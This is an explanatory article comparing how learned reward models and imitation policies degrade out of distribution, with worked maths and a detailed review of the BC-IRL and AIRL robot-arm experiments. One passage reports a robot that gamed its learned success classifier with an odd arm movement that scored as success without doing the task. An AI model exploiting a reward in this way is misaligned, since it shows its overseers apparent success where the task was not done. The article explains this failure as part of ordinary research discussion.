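# Do learned reward models or imitation policies degrade faster out of distribution?

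## Two ways to learn a task, and how their failures can be compared

Machine learning has two main ways to teach a computer a task for which nobody can write down a scoring rule. An engineer can record an expert and train a model to do what the expert did, or train a model to judge how good a result is and then search for actions that this model scores highly. Robots, game-playing programs and chatbots are built with both methods, often in combination. Both kinds of model learn from a limited set of examples and tend to get worse in conditions that those examples did not cover. Which of them gets worse sooner matters to anyone choosing a method for a robot that will leave the laboratory, or for a language model whose users will ask harder questions than those in its training data.

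### Copying the loader or judging the rack

When someone loads a dishwasher, the *state* at any moment is what is already in the rack and what is still on the counter. An *action* puts one more item somewhere in the rack. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for every possible action. In current systems, this rule is usually a neural network. A *reward model* is a learned function that assigns a number to a state, an action or a finished result. It should give a high number to a rack from which everything will come out clean, and a low number to a rack with a wine glass wedged under a frying pan.

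A *value function* is easy to confuse with a reward model because it also outputs a number, but it estimates the total reward still to come. A half-full rack may look tidy and still have a low value, because the only free space left is too small for the stockpot. Unlike the reward for a finished rack, the value also depends on who does the rest of the loading, since a skilled loader can fix problems that a clumsy one cannot. Engineers therefore usually fit a value function to runs of the current policy, and its targets change whenever the policy does, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

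*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation. Someone films a person loading the machine many times, which yields N recorded pairs of a state s and the action a that the person took. Training then looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss(π) = −(1/N) · Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the person's action in that state. If the person put a mug on the top rack and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, the pair adds 0.11 to the sum; at a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3. The loss doesn't measure whether the dishes come out clean. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same loss with the robot's goal as a further input. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model also uses this loss, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action.

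*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same films but, as defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If the person always puts plastic tubs on the top rack, an algorithm might infer that plastic near the heating element is bad. Ordinary *reinforcement learning*, which means training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, then turns the inferred reward into a policy. A known weakness of the inference is that many reward functions fit the same films. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) mentions the extreme case of a reward that is constant everywhere, which fits films of any loader because every policy is optimal under it.

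A reward model can also come from comparisons. Show someone two loaded racks and ask which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Their training rule rests on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden score r, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

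P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become likely, which means minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted reward at every moment in a clip, and assumed that the human answers at random one time in ten. For language models, engineers commonly add a small output layer to the network so that it produces one number for a prompt and its answer.

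This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The scale is also arbitrary, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes normalizing the reward every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. A raw reward of 7.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a two-unit drop in reward is not comparable to a drop in a robot's success rate.

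### The claim that judging travels better

Ng and Russell gave the best-known statement of the case for rewards. In a sentence quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they call the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The dishwasher example shows why this is plausible. If the machine is replaced by one with a different rack layout, a memorised list of placements goes wrong almost at once. The aim of getting everything out clean and unbroken still applies, and a loader who has that aim can work out new placements.

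A second argument comes from DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which bases a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Leike and colleagues separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and see practical benefits in doing so. The user does not need to know which of forty placements spoiled the load, and engineers can later use the same reward model with a more capable agent. Christiano and colleagues had already made a related point about tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, by teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons.

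Leike and colleagues concede that there are exceptions. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question is no easier than giving it, although they think checking is easier again when the user also wants an explanation.

Experiments can test whether a learned reward model, fitted to finite data, stays more useful in new conditions than an imitation policy fitted to comparable data. This claim is stronger than either statement. Ng and Russell wrote about the reward function as a definition of the task, but a network fitted to a few thousand comparisons only estimates that function, and the estimate may be wrong exactly where the new dishwasher differs from the old. Leike and colleagues wrote about the effort required of a human user, but a judgement that is easy for a person can still come out wrong when a network makes it about an unfamiliar rack. They list poor performance outside the training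 distribution among the known problems of machine learning, and regard it as relevant to their programme but not as contradicting it. The stronger claim could easily be false, because a reward model that has learned "plates at the back are good" from one kitchen depends on that kitchen as much as any imitation policy does.

### Where unfamiliar situations come from

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in training and those in use. Three sources of it matter here, and they affect policies and reward models to different degrees.

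*New inputs* come from a change in the world, such as a different dishwasher, heavier pans or harder mathematics problems. They can degrade both policies and reward models. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) proposes classifying work on generalisation by which part of the decision problem varies, such as the observations, the rewards or the rules that determine how one state leads to the next.

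*Drift* happens in an unchanged kitchen. The robot sets a bowl down slightly crooked, and the next plate no longer fits. No film shows such a rack, because the person never set a bowl down crooked. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which the policy makes more errors in unfamiliar states, and those errors lead to even less familiar states. A judge that scores finished racks one at a time doesn't have this loop.

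*Exploitation*, a failure specific to reward models, occurs when a search finds outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. Robohub's *end to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot trained to push a green object onto a red marker, with a learned classifier of success as its reward. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the robot had not done the task. Through trial and error, the robot had found an odd arm movement of a kind missing from the classifier's examples of failure. Christiano and colleagues limited this problem by collecting new comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model kept learning from the agent's latest behaviour. Plain behaviour cloning has no equivalent problem because it involves no search that could seek out the policy's errors.

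The design of an experiment can therefore favour one side. Exploitation cannot appear if a reward model only has to rank a fixed list of answers, and drift cannot appear if a cloned policy only has to predict the expert's next move in recorded states.

### How an imitator's mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on drift. Suppose a task has T steps and a bad step costs at most 1. A cloned policy, tested in states that the expert visits, picks a wrong action with probability e. Until its first mistake the policy is in the expert's states, so the rate e applies, and the chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most e. After that mistake the training data offer no guarantee. In the worst case every remaining step is lost, including the one with the mistake. A first mistake on step 1 costs T, one on step 2 costs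 T − 1, and so on:

extra cost ≤ e·T + e·(T − 1) + … + e·1 = e·T(T + 1)/2

If the error rate varies from step to step and e is the average, the mistakes may all fall at the start, and the total can reach the general bound of e·T².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum is 5.05 lost steps and the general bound is 10. A hundred unrelated decisions at the same error rate, such as labels for a hundred separate photographs, would produce 0.1 mistakes on average. The gap comes from the about 9.5% of runs that contain a mistake, which in this worst case lose roughly half their steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the sum to 20.1, about four times as much.

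This growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction task in which a model receives the correct previous output as input during training but must use its own previous output during testing. For the same e and T, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

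They also show when drift does less damage. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, and the policy has error rate e in the states the policy itself visits, then the extra cost is at most u·T·e. For u = 3, that is 0.3 steps in the example. To achieve that low error rate, they proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on all the data collected so far. In the kitchen, someone has to stand by and show the robot what to do about the crooked bowl.

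Many researchers concluded from the quadratic bound that cloning from recorded demonstrations alone is a poor method for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this conclusion depends on how one measures and trains. The paper revised the estimate of how much a policy loses after training on a given number of demonstrations. The quadratic bound still holds if one knows only the policy's per-step error, in which case the policy can lose on the order of e·T².

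Their starting point is the chance that a run contains *any* departure from the expert, which was 9.5% in the example. The expected loss is at most that chance times R, the range of total reward in a run. The older analysis counted mismatched actions, bounded the error per step by a term that shrinks with the number of demonstrations n, and multiplied by the number of steps to cover a whole run. Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic loss given earlier, which amounts to fitting the probability of entire runs. This let them bound the chance of any departure directly, with no multiplication by T. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ,

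loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task has dropped out. If a run earns a single reward at the end, R stays fixed, and a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one, provided the set of candidate policies is no larger. If every step can earn a reward, R equals T and the loss grows linearly. The experiments mostly agree. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as the horizon grew. In a task of closing brackets in the right order it grew with length, which the researchers put down to the more complex network that longer strings require.

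The result has conditions. The set of candidate policies must contain the expert, and the removal of T relies on one network serving all the steps, as is usual in practice. With an expert who acts partly at random, and rewards at every step, the quadratic dependence can return. Two later papers mark out further limits:

- Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the theorem needs the imitator to match the expert's exact action with high probability. That is feasible for a word or a button press, and infeasible for a motor command that can take any value in a range. They construct control problems in which smooth, simple imitators suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances.
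- Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who sometimes slips. Once the rate of slips exceeds roughly one divided by the number of steps, learning from recordings alone to match the error-free expert takes a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with length. If the learner can query the same fallible expert about states it has reached itself, the growth is only polynomial.

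The exponential results describe worst cases. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its error did not grow. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies remedies, including policies that commit to several actions at a time, and Simchowitz and colleagues found that such policies did better on their hard example. Their lower bound also applies to inverse reinforcement learning methods that learn only from the recordings, so inferring a reward does not protect against drift in these problems unless the learner also gets to practise.

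All these bounds compare the expert and the imitator in the same environment. A new dishwasher raises e itself, and the higher error rate then compounds. In a 100-step task with no recovery after a mistake, raising e from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the expected loss from about 5 steps to about 37. Per-step accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.0%, so someone who measured only that might call the policy robust.

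### What "faster" can mean

Comparing the two methods poses a similar problem, because their usual scores have different units. Researchers score a reward model by *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which it puts the better item first, so random guessing gets 50%. They score a policy by *task success*, on which a useless policy gets close to zero. A reward model that scores 55% is therefore nearly worthless, while a robot that loads 55% of racks properly may be of some use.

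To compare a reward model with an imitation policy, one has to turn the reward into behaviour. The simplest way is *best-of-n*: draw n answers from some policy and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose a policy solves half of a set of problems, and the reward model chooses between two of its answers. Both answers are right a quarter of the time and both are wrong a quarter of the time, so the choice matters only in the remaining half. If the reward model picks the right answer in 80% of those mixed pairs, the system solves 25 + 0.8 × 50 = 65% of the problems. If its accuracy falls to 60% on unfamiliar material and the policy's own success rate stays the same, the system solves 55%, so a 20-point drop in accuracy lowers success by 10 points. With a policy that solves 90% by itself, the same drop in accuracy lowers success from 95.4% to 91.8%, less than 4 points. The damage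 therefore depends on the policy that supplies the answers as well as on the reward model, and on how much easier it is to recognise a good answer than to produce one (the *generation-verification gap*).

The other way is *re-optimisation*, which means training a new policy on the learned reward under the changed conditions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour judge a transferred reward by taking the policy that is optimal for it in the new environment and measuring how far that policy falls short of the best possible one under the expert's true reward. This measures both methods in the same unit, but it assumes a perfect optimiser, which no laboratory has. In practice, a poor result may come from the reward or from the training that used it, and heavy optimisation can raise the learned reward's score while true quality falls.

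Either conversion gives the reward side extra computation or new data. Best-of-n uses more computation on each problem. Re-optimisation lets the new policy practise in the new kitchen, while the cloned policy has only learned from the old one. If the re-optimised policy does better, the practice may explain part of the difference. A careful experiment gives the imitation policy comparable computation or new data, or at least reports how much the reward side used.

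Even in a common unit, "degrades faster" has several readings. *Retention* is performance under shift divided by performance without it. Imagine two robots that load dishwashers, first at home and then in a strange kitchen:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Racks loaded properly at home | 95% | 60% |
| Racks loaded properly in the strange kitchen | 60% | 50% |
| Percentage points lost | 35 | 10 |
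| Retention | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Growth in failures | 8 times | 1.25 times |

Although Robot A degrades faster by every measure in the table, it still performs better than Robot B in the strange kitchen. But if a second change of the same size lowered each robot's score by as many points as the first did, A would drop to 25% and B to 40%. An experiment with a single level of shift cannot reveal this reversal, so any comparison should include both the starting level and the slope.

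Using retention also assumes that useless performance scores zero. If Robot B's figures were a judge's ranking accuracies, a fall from 60% to 50% would give a retention of 0.83, even though the judge had become no better than chance. Subtracting the 50 points expected by chance from both accuracies before dividing gives a retention of zero. For a judge that falls from 95% to 60%, the same correction lowers retention from 0.63 to 0.22.

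## A robot arm reaching for goals outside its demonstrations

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares learned rewards and learned policies on the same tests and scores both by task success. In the main task, a simulated robot arm must move its hand to a point in space. The demonstrations only show points inside a small cube, and the tests add points further and further outside it. The paper also compares two ways of learning a reward from the same demonstrations. In the hardest test, task success differed as much between those two methods as between the better one and plain cloning.

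### Why the usual objective favours the demonstrated path

Since many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, a method needs some rule for choosing one. In 2008 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule that most later methods build on. It assumes as little about the expert as the demonstrations allow. Call one complete run, from first state to last, a *trajectory* τ, and its total reward R(τ). When actions have predictable effects, the rule gives each trajectory the probability

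p(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp R over all possible trajectories.

Training then looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, by minimising

loss = −(average R of the demonstrations) + log Z.

With only two possible trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons. Here the demonstration competes with everything else the robot could have done.

Suppose there are four possible routes, two of which reach the goal, and the expert demonstrates only one of those two. A reward of 3 for that route and 0 for the others gives it a probability of 0.87 and a loss of 0.14. If the other successful route gets a reward of 2, the probability of the demonstrated route falls to 0.68 and the loss rises to 0.38. The second set of rewards is more sensible because it credits both successful routes, but it does worse on the training objective. With many demonstrations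 the other successful route would probably appear too, but with a handful it may not.

For a real robot the sum Z has far too many terms to compute. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates it from runs of a policy that trains on the current reward. AIRL, short for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, follows the same idea. In this method, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed to cope with altered dynamics, a second network called a *discriminator* estimates the probability that an action came from the expert:

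D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here f is the learned score and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. Training alternates between the discriminator, which learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy, which learns to earn higher scores. Training therefore lowers the score of places that only the policy visits, but doesn't constrain the score of places that neither the expert nor the policy visits.

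Other papers report the same tendency. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) treats overfitting to the demonstrations as a known weakness of AIRL's discriminator. One of its remedies is to use the reward from an earlier point in training instead of the final one. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes a similar flaw in a reward based on estimated closeness to the goal. Training lowers the estimate for every state outside the demonstrations, including states on a shorter path to the goal.

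### Adjusting a reward by the policy it produces

BC-IRL replaces this objective with the behaviour-cloning loss, but uses that loss to train the reward and not the policy. The training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator, and the current reward scores each state it reaches.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights from θ to θ′, so that actions leading to high scores become more likely.
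3. The program takes a batch of demonstrated states and measures how far the new policy's actions are from the expert's: loss = average of (π(s) − a)², with π now using the weights θ′.
4. It changes the reward's weights ψ in the direction that lowers this loss.

The first two steps form the inner loop, which improves the policy, and the last two form the outer loop, which improves the reward. Step 4 is unusual because the reward doesn't appear in the loss. It affects the loss only through the policy update, so the program has to differentiate through that update with the chain rule:

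∂loss/∂ψ = ∂loss/∂θ′ · ∂θ′/∂ψ

The last factor measures how the policy update would have differed under a slightly different reward. Suppose the expert moves 0.5 towards the goal and the updated policy moves 0.2, giving a loss of 0.09. A slightly higher reward near the goal would have led to a move of 0.3 and a loss of 0.04, so the program raises the reward there.

This procedure does not penalise the reward for giving a good score to an undemonstrated state. The policy also passes through many such states while it learns, and if the reward gives no guidance there, the resulting policy matches the expert badly. Szot and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at each update, and make one policy update for each reward update. The method's success depends on the learning rates, however. Across sixteen combinations of learning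 rates for the policy and the reward, the arm's success rate on the original task ranged from 100% down to 2%.

### Four paths to the centre of a plane

The first test uses a dot that moves around a plane and should stop at the centre. The four demonstrations each start from a different corner and last five steps. AIRL learned a reward in the shape of an X, high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low everywhere else. BC-IRL learned a reward that increases towards the centre from every direction.

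Szot and colleagues then froze each reward and used it to train a new policy, first from the old starting positions and then from new ones that did not overlap. Each policy trained for 5 million steps. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of a run, averaged over three training runs. "Exact maximum entropy" divides the plane into cells to compute Z without sampling. f-IRL is related to AIRL and compares where the expert and the policy spend their time.

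| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Only AIRL and f-IRL clearly got worse because of the new starts. The exact method was mediocre in both settings. Guided cost learning produced a perfect policy during training, but the reward it learned could not train another one, even from the old starts. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found the same failure with a standard modern method on simulated walking robots. The policy and the reward change together in small steps, so the final reward only has to correct the policy at that point and may be useless for training a new one. The paper's remedies included training the reward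 on the behaviour of all earlier policies, averaging several reward networks, and occasionally restarting the policy from scratch.

AIRL's average of 0.53 has a reported error of 0.78, so its runs must have differed widely. After 15 million training steps, three times the original budget, the policy trained on AIRL's reward ended at 0.08, as close as it had from the old starts. All four demonstrations end at the centre, so the X peaks in roughly the right place. The reward gives a policy that starts off the X no direction to follow, but the policy can eventually reach the centre by chance.

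This helps reconcile the experiment with theory. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that guaranteeing transfer to new starting positions is trivial in its framework, whereas guaranteeing transfer for any change in dynamics is impossible. Such a guarantee covers which policies are optimal under the learned reward, but not how long a learner takes to find one. For a robot with limited practice, a correct but uninformative reward may be as bad as a wrong one.

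BC-IRL's advantage also shrank in a harder version of the task, with an obstacle and 50 steps per run. From new starts, its policies ended at 0.79, with an error of 0.65, compared with 0.83 for the exact method and 1.42 for AIRL. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal did better than the learned one.

### A bigger cube for the arm

The main test uses a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. An attempt succeeds if the hand is within 10 centimetres of the goal by the end of 20 steps. The goals in the 100 demonstrations lie in a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the tests use larger cubes with sides of 25, 40 and 55 centimetres. The largest has about 21 times the original volume, so fewer than one in twenty of its goals fall inside the demonstrated region.

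Szot and colleagues trained a new policy in the enlarged cube for each learned reward. They also tested the original policies there without further training. These included a cloned policy and one from GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which resembles AIRL but does not produce a reusable reward.

| What moves to the new setting | Practice there | Easy (25 cm) | Medium (40 cm) | Hard (55 cm) | Retention, easy to hard |
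|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward | yes | 100% | 100% | 76% | 0.76 |
| AIRL reward | yes | 96% | 94% | 34% | 0.35 |
| BC-IRL policy | no | 94% | 70% | 48% | 0.51 |
| AIRL policy | no | 89% | 57% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GAIL policy | no | 88% | 58% | 37% | 0.42 |
| Cloned policy | no | 86% | 56% | 35% | 0.41 |

Szot and colleagues conclude that transferring a reward typically works better than transferring a policy. This holds at every level for BC-IRL's reward, but not for AIRL's. Up to the medium cube, AIRL's reward lost almost nothing, with a retention of 0.98 against 0.65 for the cloned policy. Its success then fell sharply, and by the hard cube it had lost a larger share than the cloned policy had. Tests that stopped at 40 centimetres would have suggested that both rewards were robust.

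The difference in retention between AIRL's reward and the cloned policy is small and depends on the baseline. The cloned policy has no published score in the original cube. If it was perfect there, its retention in the hard cube is 0.35, the same as that of AIRL's reward. An appendix reports 38% instead of 34% for AIRL's reward in the hard cube, which would raise its retention to 0.40. The difference is clearer in a second set of tests, which cuts the demonstrated region out of the enlarged cubes so that every start and goal is new. From easy to hard, the cloned policy fell from 73% to 39%. AIRL's reward, learned from the same demonstrations by the usual objective, fell from 98% to 34%, ending below the cloned policy. BC-IRL's reward fell from 100% to 78%.

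The cloned policy also learned, to some extent, to reach beyond the demonstrated goals. It succeeded on 56% of medium goals and 35% of hard ones. Because of the 10-centimetre tolerance, an arm that always reached for the nearest point of the original cube would succeed on about 39% and 15%. That arm would also succeed on every easy goal, whereas the cloned policy missed 14% of them.

On TriFinger, a simulated hand with three fingers, the comparison between BC-IRL and AIRL depends on whether we measure error or its relative growth. Both methods had a single demonstration, and three tests varied the starting position by increasing amounts. BC-IRL's reward gave a squared distance of 0.002 in the original setting and about 0.006 in all three tests, while AIRL's gave 0.007 and about 0.012. BC-IRL was more accurate throughout, but its error tripled while AIRL's grew by a factor of 1.7. Across the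 three tests, neither method got worse as the starting positions spread further. The experiment included no cloned policy.

Broader demonstrations can at least partly help an AIRL-type reward generalize. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) taught a simulated arm to do chores such as closing a drawer while keeping its hand at a set speed, and tried to learn the reward for the speed. When learned from one task with one target, the reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one, and a new policy trained on it did not keep to the speed. With five targets for the same task, new policies reached 82% to 93% of the right speed on unseen targets, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. After training on several tasks, the correlation on an unseen task was 0.88. The learned reward for speed stayed tied to the drawer until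 the demonstrations included other tasks, even though the speed rule has nothing to do with drawers.

### How much of the gap is practice

In the Fetch comparison, a policy trained on a transferred reward gets a million steps of practice in the enlarged cube, and the cloned policy gets none. In the hard cube, the policy trained on BC-IRL's reward scores 76% and the cloned policy scores 35%, a gap of 41 points. BC-IRL's own policy scores 48% when moved there without practice, so 13 of the 41 points were present before any practice in the new setting, and the other 28 came with practice. In the medium cube, the split is 14 and 30. Practice under the learned reward accounts for about two-thirds of the advantage in both cubes.

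However, practice requires a reward, which the cloned policy doesn't provide. AIRL's reward was too poor for practice to help in the hard cube. After the same million steps, its new policies succeeded 34% of the time, slightly less than the 38% its old policy managed with no practice. In the medium cube, where the reward still worked, practice raised success from 57% to 94%. The learning curves fit this account, since all methods learned at a similar pace in the original cube and a gap opened between the two rewards as the goals spread out. AIRL's reward might have recovered in the hard cube with more steps, as it did on the plane, but the arm's tests all used the same number of steps.

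In an appendix, Szot and colleagues transferred the policy along with the reward and continued training. With BC-IRL, this gave 80% success in the hard cube, against 76% for a new policy, so starting from the old policy helped little. With AIRL, when the demonstrated region was cut out, the old policy went from solving 74% of the easy goals to solving 5% after further training on its own reward. A new policy trained on that same reward solved nearly all of them, so the reward alone can't explain the drop. The appendix offers no explanation.

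BC-IRL's 13-point lead without new practice might still come from practice in the original cube, since its policy learned by trial and error and the cloned one did not. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) found that this difference can matter. In simulated rooms, a policy trained with PPO on a hand-written reward reached 96.75% of its goals from start and goal positions it had never practised, and it beat a cloned policy even after the cloned policy received twice as many demonstrations. But in the Fetch test, AIRL's policy also learned by trial and error and beat the cloned policy by only 3 points, so most of BC-IRL's lead probably comes from its better reward.

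The missing experiment is to train the cloned policy further on BC-IRL's reward in the enlarged cube. This would show whether cloning is a worse starting point or only lacks a reward to train on. For a robot that must work immediately in an unfamiliar place, the relevant comparison is 48% against 35%. If it can first train in a simulator of that place, the relevant figure for the reward is 76%.

Some later work gives reward learning even more help. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) transfers rewards to new combinations of a goal and a robot's physical properties, each seen before separately. On a simulated running robot, the method reached 95% of the expert's return when given a fifth of the states from an expert's run in the new setting, 27% when given a twentieth, and 4% when given none. The three rival methods also scored 6% or less without any of these states.

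## When the physics changes: which learned rewards survive

The case for learning a reward looks strongest when the goal stays the same but actions have new effects, such as when a wall moves, a robot gets longer legs, or someone wires a motor backwards. The expert's actions are then the wrong way to reach that goal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes inverse reinforcement learning as a more generalizable alternative to cloning, because it looks for key features of the expert's behaviour instead of mimicking actions. But a learned reward can also depend on the old actions, and then it fails along with the policy.

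### A corridor with its buttons swapped

Imagine a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5. A robot has three buttons: left, right and stop. The expert starts in cell 3 and presses right twice, then stop. Later, an electrician accidentally swaps the wires for left and right, so that "right" moves the robot left and "left" moves it right.

After the swap, a cloned policy still presses "right" in cell 3 and moves to cell 2. It has no demonstrations from there, and if it keeps pressing "right" it ends up at the left wall. Suppose a reward model has learned to give one point for every press of "right". In the original corridor, a policy trained on this reward goes to cell 5 and keeps pushing against the wall. After the swap, a new policy trained on it pushes against the left wall, however long it trains. A reward of one point for each step spent in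 cell 5 doesn't depend on the buttons, so a new policy trained on that reward can discover by trial and error that "left" now leads to the charger.

Both rewards send the robot to the charger in the original corridor, so its behaviour there gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

### Why so many rewards fit

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a whole class of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

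r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever Φ adds when the robot enters a state, it subtracts on the next step. Over a long run everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In general, demonstrations from an optimal expert are therefore not enough to tell r from r′.

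Engineers sometimes add such terms on purpose, a practice called *reward shaping*, because they can speed up learning. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step in cell 5, staying there is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Cell 4 is then worth 9, cell 3 is worth 8.1 and cell 2 is worth 7.29. If Φ takes these values, moving from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and moving to cell 2 earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54. The robot no longer has to look ahead, because a wrong move immediately earns a negative reward.

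This shaping does no harm after the swap if the reward depends on the cell the robot reaches. But a reward network that receives only the current cell and the button can store the same numbers as "in cell 3, right gives 0 and left gives −1.54". The two versions agree everywhere in the original corridor. After the swap, the second version still gives 0 for pressing right, so the best plan under it leads to the left wall.

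Fu and colleagues show that AIRL learns this second kind of reward if its score can depend freely on the action. Training is complete when the discriminator cannot distinguish the expert from the policy and outputs one half everywhere. The discriminator's formula then gives exp f(s, a) = π(a | s), so the learned score f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This reward contains the same information as the expert's policy, so new physics can make it fail for the same reason the policy fails.

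### Averaging over the candidates

When many rewards fit the demonstrations, one option is to average them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose this as a compromise between picking any reward that fits, which they consider too optimistic, and preparing for the worst one, which they consider too cautious. They average over a bounded set of rewards, chosen so that no expert policy gets more weight than another in the original environment. The average, or *centroid*, has a simple formula. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid gives a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other. In states the expert never visited, their algorithm gives every action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. If the expert acts partly at random, the centroid is the logarithm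 of the expert's action probabilities, which is also what unrestricted AIRL learns.

Planning with this reward still differs from transferring the expert's policy directly, because a planner can accept a loss now for a gain later. In the swapped corridor, the copied policy leaves cell 3 in the wrong direction. A planner with γ = 0.9 instead presses left twice for no reward, reaches the charger at cell 5, and collects 1 per step for stopping there, as the expert did. This plan has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, compared with 6.8 for pacing between cells 3 and 2, which gives rewards of 1 and 1/3 in turn. With γ = 0.7, the values are 1.6 and 2.4, so the planner paces forever. Planning with the centroid reward therefore succeeds here only if γ is high enough, and only because the demonstration shows the expert stopping at the goal.

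Lazzati and Metelli's simulations use a 10 × 10 grid with reversed arrow buttons. The resulting policies replay the expert's actions as far as the new grid allows. An appendix compares them with direct transfer of the expert's policy, but the simulations show how behaviour changes without measuring success at a known task. Lazzati and Metelli offer a principled choice for someone with no further information, but little evidence that this choice recovers what the expert wanted.

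### Rewards that cannot see the action

Fu and colleagues add information by assuming that the goal concerns only states. They split AIRL's score into two networks:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

The network h absorbs the shaping, and only g goes to the new environment. Since g never receives the action, it cannot learn to reward pressing a button. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and actions have predictable effects, then the ideal g equals the true reward up to a constant. The proof also requires that chains of links connect all states, where two states are linked if the robot can reach both from some third state in one step. The stop button ensures this in the corridor. Conversely, the paper proves that, within its framework, a reward that leads to the right policy under every possible physics must depend on the state alone.

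The restriction has a drawback, because a reward that ignores actions cannot penalize effort, for example. On the unmodified Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version whose reward also depends on actions.

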